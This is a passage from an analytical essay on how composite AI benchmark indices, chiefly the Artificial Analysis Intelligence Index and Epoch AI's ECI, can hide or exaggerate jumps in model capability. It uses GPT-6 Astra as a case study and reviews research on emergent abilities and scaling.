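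The proof relies on conditions that AI benchmarks do not meet. Donoho and Jin's later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014), describes the problem as deciding whether all the observations come independently from one distribution, F, or a small fraction ε of them comes from another distribution, G. In the 2004 work, F is a standard normal distribution and G is the same distribution shifted upwards. An analyst therefore needs many independent tests and has to know how their results are distributed when nothing unusual has happened.

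Independence is the condition that real benchmarks break most badly, since many things move several scores at once:

- **Effort settings.** Developers let users choose how long a model works on a problem. According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, the composite score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 varies by 23 points between its lowest and highest settings.
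- **Graders.** Artificial Analysis, which publishes that composite score, uses one language model to mark answers on several tests. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the graders of three tests and updated a fourth in August, most models moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 without any change to the model.
- **Safety filters.** A filter that blocks dangerous requests can lower a model's scores in cybersecurity and biology together.

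In the ten-test example, any two tests have a correlation of 0.5, so the average is as noisy as an average of fewer than two independent tests. Subtracting the index removes most of this dependence if the shared part affects all tests alike. Peter Hall and Jin published a version of higher criticism for correlated noise in 2010, but it requires knowing the correlations, and there is little data for estimating them when a benchmark is only a few months old.

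Most AI indices also contain about ten tests, so theorems about very large numbers of tests are only a rough guide. For an index of that size, the largest adjusted deviation is probably the better choice, because it is easy to explain and the analyst can see which test moved.

### Weights

Many indices weight their tests unequally, so a change of Δ on a test with weight w moves the total by wΔ. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average, and its publisher has changed the weights several times. In version 4.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 20% to GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional office work, and 4% to a measure of how well models avoid inventing facts. A 40-point rise on GDPval-AA v2 would have added 8 points to the index, while the same rise on the other measure would have added 1.6.

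Version 4.3 of the index, from September 2026, gave 10% of its weight to Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 complex tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 59.1% on it, against 39.9% for the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This 19.2-point lead accounted for 1.9 points of the gap between Astra's index score of 53 and Sol's 47. If Astra had been no better than Sol on anything else, it would have scored only about two points higher on the index, the same as the gap between the joint leaders and the next model on the list.

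How much a test affects an index depends on how its scores are scaled as well as on its published weight. AA-Briefcase tests models on long office projects and reports Elo ratings, a chess system that infers strength from head-to-head comparisons. Elo has no natural zero or maximum, so the ratings have to be converted before they can be averaged with other scores. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the conversion as (Elo − 500)/2000, cut off at 0 and 1. When Artificial Analysis (2026) added the test in September, Astra was about 85 Elo points ahead of Sol, which in standard Elo terms means winning about 62% of comparisons. Under the current formula, that lead becomes 4.25 points out of 100 on the test and, at a weight of 15%, 0.6 points on the index. Dividing by 1000 instead would have doubled that contribution at the same published weight.

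Equal weights don't avoid the problem. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, introduced a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis that covers eleven fields:

- chip design
- cybersecurity
- biology
- finance
- law
- quantitative trading
- AI systems that improve AI
- hardware design
- materials science
- alignment
- software engineering

They argue that AI revenue will at first be concentrated in such fields, so they reject weighting each industry by its share of the economy. They leave out government, real estate and insurance, which in effect gives those industries a weight of zero.

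According to the business site Under30CEO, each of the eleven fields counts equally. A model that went from solving nothing to solving everything in one field would therefore gain 9.1 points overall. At launch in November 2026, the best total was 12%, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. A model that scores 12% in every field gets the same total as one that scores 66% in two fields and zero in the other nine, although the second model would matter far more to people in those two fields.

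SemiAnalysis lists 206 tasks, or about 19 per field. Suppose a model scores 12% in every field, and its successor scores 52% in one field and 12% in the rest. If repeated attempts at a task add little information, the gain in that field is about 2.9 standard errors, while the overall score rises by 3.6 points, or 1.1 standard errors.

The weight given to each field can also change which model ranks first. The Turkish technology site Tamindir reports in *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 led GDPx with 12%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. SemiAnalysis found that safety filters had lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and Astra ranks first when those three fields are excluded.

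An overall score can hide a weakness as easily as a strength. Later that month, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the overall lead despite doing badly at software engineering.

### When the index changes version

An index needs new tests as old ones saturate. If tests with a fifth of the weight are at their ceilings, a general advance that adds ten points to every other test score raises the total by only eight. Artificial Analysis dropped a test of instruction-following in June 2026 and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, in September, because both were saturated. It had put off changes to keep the index stable during major launches, then brought some forward because the best models were improving quickly.

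Each new version breaks the series. The Decoder, in *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google...*, reports that the move to version 4.0 in January lowered the top score from 73 to 50. Later versions changed the scores of the same models again:

| Model | v4.1 or v4.1.1 | v4.3 | v5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 42 | 26 | |
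| GPT-6 Astra | | 53 | 57 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | | 53 | 49 |

The version 5.0 figures come from a comparison that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 models. Some of the differences may be due to effort settings, which the announcements do not always state.

Opus 5 led the index with 63 in August, and Astra and Fable 5.1 led it with 53 in September. A chart joining these two scores would show the frontier falling by ten points, although it had risen by two on the version of the index that scored all three models. A version change that lowers scores this much could hide a large jump in capability, and one that raises them could be mistaken for a jump.

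Version 5, which Artificial Analysis released in late October, also changed how models compare. Astra and Fable 5.1 went from a tie to an eight-point gap. IT之家 reports that the gap between the overall leader and the best open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, grew from 3 points to 12, though the files for that model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had not yet been released. No model had become better or worse. Half of version 5's weight was on tests that weren't in version 4.3, and it gave more weight to private questions, which developers can't train on. Version 5 may better measure a difference that public questions had hidden, but the wider gap isn't evidence that the leader suddenly pulled away.

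A publisher can link two versions by running both on the same models. The simplest method adds back the points that one model lost between versions, but the result depends heavily on which model is used. Astra's 53 on version 4.3 becomes 63 on the older scale if the link is Fable 5, 65 if it is Opus 5, and 69 if it is MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Weaker models may have lost more points because the new tests are harder, in which case no single correction can be right for every model.

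A straight line through all three models allows for this:

v4.3 score ≈ 1.24 × v4.1 score − 25.9

The line puts Astra at about 64 on the old scale, one point above Opus 5. But it is off by more than a point for both Fable 5 and Opus 5, so it is too imprecise to confirm an advance of one or two points. A good conversion needs many more models, tested at the same settings on both versions. They should cover the whole range of scores and come from several developers, since a model that happens to be strong on the new tests would distort the conversion.

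Four tests, which together carry 35% of the weight in version 5, were already in the last edition of version 4.3 in the same form. Averaging those four with fixed weights gives a score that can be compared across the two versions. This average covers only part of the index, but if the total moves suddenly and the average doesn't, the new tests are a more likely cause than the models.

Linking also requires the publisher to test older models. Raschka (2026), in *aa intelligence index*, describes a gallery that includes 87 models with pages at Artificial Analysis, only 15 of which had a version 5.0 total at the start of November. Raschka keeps scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 side by side and warns that a difference between versions may reflect the tests as well as the models. Globaia, which runs a dashboard of AI progress, dropped the Intelligence Index because version 5 covered only the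 newest models and could no longer show the period since 2023. It now uses Epoch AI's ECI. Artificial Analysis charts long-term progress with a separate Progress Index built on similar principles.

### Why people still average

The most basic advantage of averaging is that it reduces noise. On GDPx, a model that scores 12% in every field has a standard error of about 7.5 points in a single field but only 2.3 in the total. An improvement spread across all fields may therefore be clear in the average even if it is too small to detect in any one field.

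An average also makes cherry-picking harder. Suppose two equally capable models take ten tests, each with an independent error of 3 points per model. The first model will appear to lead by about 6.5 points on its most favorable test, but the difference between the two averages will usually be less than 2 points. Developers have room to pick favorable tests because no model leads on all nine in version 5 of the Intelligence Index. When that version launched, Anthropic could claim first place on three tests and OpenAI on two, while Kimi K3.1 Pro led on another. If an index's weights were public before a model's release, the model's developer can't choose how much each test counts, though the index's publisher still can.

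For some questions, the average is the right measure. If a company divides its use of a model equally among ten kinds of work, a 40-point jump in one of them yields a gain of four points overall. The index reflects that gain accurately if its weights resemble the company's workload.

Readers who care about only one field can use the same index if its publisher shows the category scores beside the total. Raschka's gallery does this with a profile of four categories. Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26, but its category scores range from 13 in science to 41 in knowledge work. If its successor gained 40 points in science and nothing elsewhere, the total would rise by 10 points and the science score would rise from 13 to 53.

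## Indices that place all models on one scale

A plain average gives a point on a saturated test the same weight as a point on a test that models mostly fail, and it has to start again whenever its tests change. The ECI avoids both problems by using a latent scale, which a statistical model infers from the scores. It corrects much of the distortion that saturation causes in a single chart, but it can still miss a jump because of how Ho and colleagues built it.

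### Building the scale

Ho and colleagues took their data from Epoch AI's collection of benchmark results. Epoch ran some of the tests itself, with the same set-up for every model, and gathered other results from outside sources whose set-ups varied. Ho and colleagues dropped every model with three results or fewer, which left 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have 6,802 scores, so four-fifths were missing.

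They assumed that each score follows the S-shaped relation σ(α(C − D)) and searched for the capabilities C, difficulties D and slopes α that fit best:

1. Set every capability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1.
2. Calculate the score that these values predict for each of the 1,324 pairs, subtract it from the real score and square the difference.
3. Adjust all the values together until the sum of the squares is as small as possible. A small penalty on large values stops them from running off towards infinity where the scores say little.
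4. Fix the zero point and the unit by choosing one benchmark as an anchor.

The last step is necessary because many sets of values fit the scores equally well. The predictions stay the same if you add 3 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, the old common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1. That leaves 253 numbers to estimate, with about five scores per number.

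The result is fairly stable. Fitting the model to 100 random selections of the benchmarks gave a median rate of frontier progress of 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full set. Changing the anchor also made little difference.

To give the units a practical meaning, they compared capabilities with METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, and checked it on the rest:

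time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, this gives a horizon of about three hours. The horizon doubles with every 0.19-unit increase in capability, or about every four months at the usual rate of progress. The fit is good, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect), compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. Some agreement is expected, though, because capability and horizon both rise with a model's release date.

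The public index is rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which makes one of Ho and colleagues' units worth about 24 ECI points. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI has since replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one. The new fit keeps the S-shaped relation, but it starts from very broad assumptions about each value and returns a range of plausible values instead of a single best one.

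### What stitching repairs

Suppose an easy test has difficulty 0, and both it and a harder test have a slope of 1. Model B takes both and scores 88% and 27%. The first score puts B two units above the easy test, and the second puts it one unit below the hard test, so the hard test has a difficulty of 3. Model A takes only the easy test and scores 50%, so its capability is 0. Model C takes only the hard test and scores 73%, so its capability is 4. A and C can be compared on the same scale, even though they share no test, because B took both.

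If C's successor has a capability of 5, it would score 99.3% on the easy test, compared with C's 98.2%, and 88% on the hard test, compared with C's 73%. Because the easy test is nearly saturated, the scale registers the improvement mainly through the hard test.

In practice the slopes are unknown too, so each new benchmark needs at least two models that have also taken other benchmarks, and many more to average out the noise. Epoch AI lists such pairs, including GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, they scored 87% and 58%. On the much harder FrontierMath, they scored 20% and 3%. A model far stronger than GPT-5 mini could gain little more on the competition problems, but its FrontierMath score can still place it on the scale.

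Stitching benchmarks together can also correct impressions formed one release at a time. In a version of the fit that included older models, Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 1 unit from GPT-4 to GPT-5, though many people had found the later step less impressive. They suggest it felt smaller because more notable models came out in between, but they warn that data on the early models are sparse.

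Saturated tests need no special treatment in such a fit, because they lose influence by themselves. Under Epoch's current noise formula, the standard error of a capability estimated from one test alone is roughly

2σ_b / (α√(s(1 − s)))

where s is the expected score and σ_b is the typical scatter of scores on that benchmark when s is 50%. The table assumes a scatter of 10 percentage points and uses the slopes that Epoch AI gives for two benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 145.4.

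| Expected score | Standard error from ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) | Standard error from WeirdML (slope 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 ECI points | 5.0 ECI points |
| 90% | 3.2 | 8.3 |
| 98% | 6.8 | 17.9 |

ARC-AGI is a set of abstract visual puzzles, and WeirdML tests models on unusual machine-learning tasks. When a model's expected score on either test rises from 50% to 98%, that test has less than a tenth of its previous statistical weight.

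### Near the top of every test

An index that gives saturated tests less weight has to rely more on other tests. If a model scores near the maximum on every test it took, the data put no upper limit on how capable it could be.

Epoch AI enters a perfect score as 99.9% because its formula doesn't work with 100%. On the ARC-AGI curve, a score of 99% corresponds to an ECI of about 167, and 99.9% to about 178. This difference of less than one item on a 100-item test amounts to 11 ECI points. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so the difference would represent about nine months of progress.

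Epoch avoids such readings by including a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. A model that had saturated nearly every benchmark would therefore get no ECI. The original least-squares version would have given it a finite figure, but one determined by the penalty on large values.

Estimates at the frontier have become less certain. The 90% interval is 2.8 points wide for OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, and 3.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. For Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, it is 6.4 points, or five and a half months of progress. Not all of this increase is due to saturation. Epoch defines the scale by the two models at 130 and 150, so uncertainty grows with distance from them in either direction. GPT-4, at 126, has an interval of 9.3 points.

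Faulty items can limit the highest achievable score on a test, but the S-shaped relation has no parameter for this ceiling. If no model can score above 84%, the fit treats the test as though a sixth of its range were left. At that score the test still has more than half the weight it would have at 50%, so it keeps lowering the best models' estimated ability even though it can no longer measure it. Giving the test a shallower slope can offset part of the error, but this distorts its readings of weaker models.

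### New tests of unknown difficulty

Harder tests are the obvious remedy, but a new test's difficulty is poorly known because most models score near zero on it, where the curve is flat. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

If the best model scores 2% on a test, that score alone is not enough to estimate when models will reach 50%, because the time also depends on the test's slope. With a slope of 1, the test's difficulty is 3.9 units above the model's capability, and progress of 0.55 units a year would close that gap in about seven years. With a slope of 3, the gap is 1.3 units and would close in less than two and a half years.

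Now suppose the next model scores 50%. Its capability may have risen by 3.9 units, or the test may be easier than first estimated, with scores that rise faster as capability increases. Epoch refits all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so a surprising result can change the estimates for the test as well as the model. Revising the test's estimates is often right, because its difficulty was probably overestimated at first. But a real jump on a new test causes the same kind of surprise, and the refit can wrongly attribute part of the jump to the test. A reader can't tell how much from the latest ECI table alone.

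Epoch AI notes that refitting may also shift the values of models whose own scores have not changed. A jump measured from a record published in June to one published in September may therefore include a small change in the scale itself.

### A jump in one field

The scale represents each model's capability as a single number, so it poorly captures an improvement confined to one field. The number rises a little, and the rest of the improvement goes into the residual, which is the difference between the model's actual score and the score the fit predicts.

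Residuals have shown differences between developers. Ho and colleagues found that on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic had optimized its models more for code, and Google DeepMind more for tasks that mix text and images.

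They also cite an analysis that Greg Burnham published at Epoch, which applied principal components analysis, a method of finding groups of scores that vary together across models, to nearly the same data. Two components explained most of the variation, and one was close to the general capability that the ECI measures. Burnham named the other "Claudiness" because it combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a common profile among Claude models. A new model could score much higher on this second component, with better coding and worse vision, without any change in its ECI.

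How much a narrow jump raises the ECI depends on the slope of the test where it occurs. If ten tests have equal scatter and a model scores about 50% on each, each test's influence is proportional to the square of its slope. A model might improve on one test by an amount that would normally come with ten more ECI points, and not improve on the other nine. If that test has ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 and the others have WeirdML's 0.08, the model's ECI rises by 4.3 points. If the slopes are swapped, it rises by less than 0.2. These weights follow from the slopes rather than from a judgement of each test's importance, whereas the publisher of a plain average must set the weights by hand.

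The number of tests in a field also affects the index. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence, though the questions would be the same. They suspect their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. If so, a jump in those fields would raise a model's score more than an equal jump in a field with only one test.

The Bayesian version also estimates the scatter of each benchmark separately, and it gives less weight to tests whose scores often depart from the general pattern. Scores can also depart from the pattern because models are improving at a different pace in one field than in others, so the fit can discount real progress as noise.

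Epoch also publishes separate indices for fields with at least two benchmarks, which restore some of the detail that the single number leaves out. The cybersecurity index even uses tests that the general ECI omits. If a model has a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160, its mathematics scores are those expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch scales all of these indices to the level of the general ECI, so they don't show whether models as a whole are better at mathematics than at programming.

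### How much headroom the index needs

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* called the index "Saturation-proof" at its launch. The label does not guarantee that the ECI will stay informative just because one of its tests still has headroom, meaning items too difficult for the best model.

Epoch requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so a model with only one would have no ECI. Without that rule, a score of 50% on one test with WeirdML's slope would place the model within about eight ECI points either way (a 90% interval), or seven months of progress. A test with ARC-AGI's steeper slope would narrow that to less than three months, but it would be useful for less time. A model's expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 ECI points on the steeper test, or eleven months at the present rate, compared with 35 points, or two and a half years, on the shallower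 one. These figures assume that the test's difficulty and slope are known exactly, which is least likely for the hardest and newest tests.

If the only test in the ECI that still separated frontier models consisted of puzzles, the index would in effect be a puzzle score for those models.

A more defensible claim is that the index remains informative about general capability as long as several tests in different fields still have room for higher scores and enough models have done moderately well on them to establish their difficulty. The index can run out of evidence even though, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes, its scale has no maximum.

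### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, two difficult tests. ARC-AGI-3 is a successor to ARC-AGI in which the player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. Epoch measured 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, or 40 of 41 problems. Astra later solved the remaining problem, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

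Astra scored 99.9% using a harness (the software that connects a model to a test) that included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, also scored Astra on its standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and there it got 62.7%. The previous best on comparable terms was 30.16%, from Claude Opus 5 in July, so the record more than doubled in six weeks. The gap between the 99.9% and Opus 5's 30.16% reflects a change of harness as well as a change of model.

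Epoch AI gave Astra an ECI of 167. The previous record was 162.5, set by Claude Fable 5 in June. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, a gain of 4.5 points would take nearly four months. It took nearly three, so Astra was about one month ahead of the trend. If Astra's score is as uncertain as Fable 5's, it could be anywhere from two months behind the trend to four months ahead.

The difference matters if governments or companies attach consequences to such a trend. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a threshold for automated AI research that depends on measuring AI progress, establishing its usual rate and checking whether a new model breaks the trend. Astra would hardly have registered if the measure were the ECI, but it might well have if the measure were ARC-AGI-3.

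The index may have hidden a jump. By September, the best models already scored high on many older tests, so those tests could add little to Astra's total however much it had improved. FrontierMath Tier 4 also became too easy to measure Astra precisely. Astra answered 40 of 41 problems correctly, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 87% to 99.9%. If the tier had a slope of 0.21, that range would cover 26 ECI points, nearly two years of progress, and about two-thirds of it would lie above the point that matches Astra's actual score on the tier. Some of Astra's success could also have lowered the estimated difficulty of the hardest tests when the index was refit, rather than raising Astra's ECI score. If the ECI doesn't include ARC-AGI-3, Astra's leap on that test could not have raised the index.

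On the other reading, the index correctly discounted two narrow gains. The leap on ARC-AGI-3 looks less extraordinary on an S-shaped curve than in percentage points, because it crossed the steepest part. Astra's ECI is 5.4 points above Opus 5's. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope, a gain of that size would take a model from 30% to about 57%, close to the 62.7% Astra achieved. On a test with WeirdML's slope, it would take the model only to 40%, and Astra's result would be a large surprise. Much of the case for a jump therefore depends on the slope of ARC-AGI-3, and few models have scored high enough to establish it.

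Gains in other kinds of work were smaller. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether models can operate a computer, OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This gain is smaller than Astra's ECI lead over Sol would predict at either of the two slopes above. Astra was also faster, taking about 40 minutes per task compared with Sol's 75. Speed may matter a great deal to someone paying for the work, but the ECI does not account for it.

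Artificial Analysis's composite index gives evidence for both readings. In its first results, which OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reproduces, Astra performed about as well as Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026) had just put Sol at 61, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1, and the straight-line conversion had suggested about 64 for Astra. Days later, Artificial Analysis's *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that Astra led Sol by six points and tied Fable 5.1 on the new version of the index.

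A hidden jump would explain why Astra's advantage appeared when harder tests replaced saturated ones, but so would new tests that happened to suit Astra. Fable 5.1, released in the same week, was level with Astra even on the new version. So if there was a hidden jump in general capability, either Anthropic made much the same one at the same time, or the composite also hid Astra's lead over Fable 5.1. This makes the discounting reading somewhat more likely, at least for general capability, but it doesn't count against the gains in mathematics and interactive puzzles.

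Both readings assume that a point represents the same increase in ability at 165 as at 150. The essay *General capability* objects that modelling assumptions determine the scale's spacing, as they do with IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as the step from 85 to 100. Ho and colleagues' own checks lend this some support. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted their data about as well as the S-shaped curve, and the two would space models differently near the ends of a test. The order of the models is more reliable than the distances between them. Those distances are more reliable over a long stretch covered by many overlapping tests than over the last few points at the top, which make up all of Astra's gain over Fable 5.

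Four pieces of evidence would go a long way towards settling the matter:

- **Astra's residuals.** If it beat its predicted scores on nearly every test that still had headroom, the saturated tests were holding its ECI down. If it beat them only in mathematics and puzzles, the gain was narrow.
- **An ECI without exhausted tests.** Epoch could recalculate Astra's position from those tests on which it scored between 10% and 90%. A result far above 167 would point to masking.
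- **A fit frozen in August.** Placing Astra on the difficulties and slopes estimated before its release would show how much of its success the later refit attributed to easier tests. Since the first estimates for new tests tend to be too high, this would give something like an upper limit on the jump.
- **New tests in other fields.** Sol, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Astra would all have to take them, with the same harness and effort settings. The tests should cover work such as research, law or running a long project, and be hard enough that all four models fail many items.

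The last would be the strongest evidence, because the other three reuse scores from a collection that may lack the relevant tests. If Astra led the earlier models in most of the new fields by clearly more than its ECI predicts, the index hid a jump. If its lead was about as large as predicted, the September figure was correct in being near the trend.

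## Smooth totals made of abrupt parts

A new model's ECI can land near the trend, as GPT-6 Astra's did, even if some of its abilities jumped. Earlier measures of AI progress have also followed smooth curves, which makes it easy to assume that nothing jumped. The best known of these curves track loss, the quantity that developers reduce in training. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and researchers average this over a large body of text. As models have grown, average loss has fallen along a power law, so each doubling in size removes about the same percentage of the loss that can still be removed.

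The argument from smooth curves to the absence of jumps goes like this:

1. A measure that combines many abilities has improved smoothly.
2. Every ability that matters contributes to this measure.
3. If one of these abilities had jumped, the measure would have jumped too.
4. So no ability that matters has jumped.
5. Progress will continue as before, so none will.

Such measures often improve smoothly. Premise 2 is false wherever there is a coverage gap, and smooth progress in the past is not enough to support the forecast in step 5. But the argument would fail even without these problems, because a jump in one ability may not show in the total.

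### What a smooth total rules out

Suppose an index tracks 1,000 abilities, each worth a tenth of a point. Each ability is either absent or complete, and switches on at a random moment over ten years. About 100 switch on each year, so the index rises by ten points a year, give or take about one. Its chart is close to a straight line, although every ability arrived instantly. A thousand abilities that all improved gradually over the ten years would give nearly the same line.

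The line does rule out many abilities arriving at once. If 200 abilities had switched on together, the index would have risen 20 points at once. If the index never rises more than two points above its trend, unexpected arrivals can account for only about 2% of its weight, unless other abilities got worse at the same time. But 2% of the weight is 20 abilities, and one of them could be the one someone was worried about.

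### Skills that switch on one at a time

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a theory of why loss falls so smoothly. They suppose that predicting text depends on a very large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. Their theory has three assumptions:

- A network has either learned a quantum or it hasn't.
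- Networks learn the most useful quanta first, and larger networks learn more of them.
- The frequency with which text calls on each quantum follows a power law. The k-th most common one is needed with probability pₖ = k^−(α+1)/ζ(α+1), where ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the loss is b on text whose quantum the network lacks, and a once the network has learned it. A network with the first n quanta still pays the extra b − a whenever the text needs a later one. Adding up the probabilities of all the later ones gives its average loss:

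Lₙ ≈ a + (b − a) × n^−α / (αζ(α+1))

This is a smooth power law in n. If every quantum uses the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), it is also a power law in network size.

The formula also shows how little each new quantum changes the total loss. The n-th quantum removes about α/n of the loss that can still be removed. With α = 0.4, the hundredth quantum removes about 0.4%, and the ten-thousandth about 0.004%. This is dilution again, except that the weights depend on how often a skill is needed to predict text. A skill that people rarely write about, such as finding a particular kind of flaw in an operating system, would barely affect the loss, even if someone could do great harm with it.

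Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to say whether the sum of a different set of three bits in a 100-bit string was odd or even. Some subtasks came up far more often than others, following a power law. As the researchers increased the size of the network or the amount of training data, average loss fell smoothly. Each subtask, however, had a rough threshold of size or data below which networks failed to learn it and above which they succeeded.

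This shows that abrupt learning can produce smooth totals in a problem built for the purpose. The evidence from real language models was more mixed. Michaud and colleagues tested seven Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about ten million tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. The theory can explain this by supposing that most tokens draw on many quanta. The researchers concede that a single smooth process might be a simpler explanation, and they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also had no repeated training runs to check whether the sharp drops were noise.

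*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, a 2024 extension of the theory, relaxes that assumption so that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel. The total is smooth in both versions of the theory.

### When the scoring rule makes the jump

A chart for one task can also mislead in the opposite way, by showing a leap when the underlying ability grew steadily. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers argued over how many of the best-known leaps were like this.

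The dispute began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On tasks such as arithmetic, scores stayed near zero or chance across a range of model sizes and then rose sharply.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule had caused many of these leaps. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit sum right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the average number of wrong digits falls by exactly one each time, from 3.5 to 0.5, but the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.2% to 3%, 17% and 59%. A small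 test exaggerates the effect. On 100 questions, the weakest of these models would score zero nearly four times in five and appear unable to add at all.

They ran several experiments:

- **Two scoring rules for the same answers.** Four models of the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When only an exact answer counted, performance on the longer answers leapt at the largest sizes. When the researchers counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct the answer, the same outputs improved smoothly.
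- **More questions.** With a larger test, even the smallest models turned out to be right more often than chance, and the leap under exact scoring became a smooth rise.
- **Published claims.** In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, at most five of 39 scoring rules showed possible emergence. Two all-or-nothing rules accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed by hand. When the team rescored Google's LaMDA models with a rule that takes account of the probability given to the right option, their leaps disappeared.
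- **Leaps made to order.** Image networks improved smoothly at reproducing pictures. The researchers then counted only pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff, and a sudden "ability" appeared.

The first two experiments are the most convincing, because they kept the models and the task the same and changed only the measurement. The 92% figure is harder to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results used those two rules. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, also objects that the search for emergence across the 39 rules used a very strict threshold, and it disputes the claim that the abilities "evaporate" when the scoring changes.

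Some accounts of the work claimed more than the experiments could support. In an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Schaeffer suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities in larger models. The paper says that nothing in it should be read as claiming that language models *cannot* have emergent abilities, and it accepts that some may be real and others products of the metric.

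Wei answered in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often want the exact answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and 37 is of little use to them. In Wei's view, the leap matters even if there may be smooth improvement underneath. Wei also gave counterexamples, including a task of writing words in the phonetic alphabet, where the loss itself bent sharply at a certain model size, so a harsh scoring rule can't be the whole explanation. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic similarly said in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that discontinuities remain in the literature even under continuous metrics.

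The other dispute was about prediction. Wei and colleagues had already seen loss improve in small models whose task scores were still close to chance, but this hadn't enabled them to predict when the scores would rise sharply. Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, explains why this is hard. An athlete's jump height may grow steadily while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply, and a coach who measures height can predict when the athlete will clear it. For many real tasks, nobody knows in advance which simpler abilities the task consists of, so researchers don't know what to measure. A smooth quantity that they identify only after the jump explains it but comes too late to predict it.

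### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments mostly track single training runs, which researchers can measure at many closely spaced points. The results support the view that abrupt changes can be real and that averages hide them.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) divides the total loss into parts that change in similar ways during training. Some parts improve suddenly while the total shows no sudden change. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) addresses the objection about scoring rules more directly. It measures the probability of the correct token, which needs no cutoff, and still finds sharp rises, both during training and from one model size to the next. These rises coincide with the model learning particular attention patterns, which determine the earlier words it draws on.

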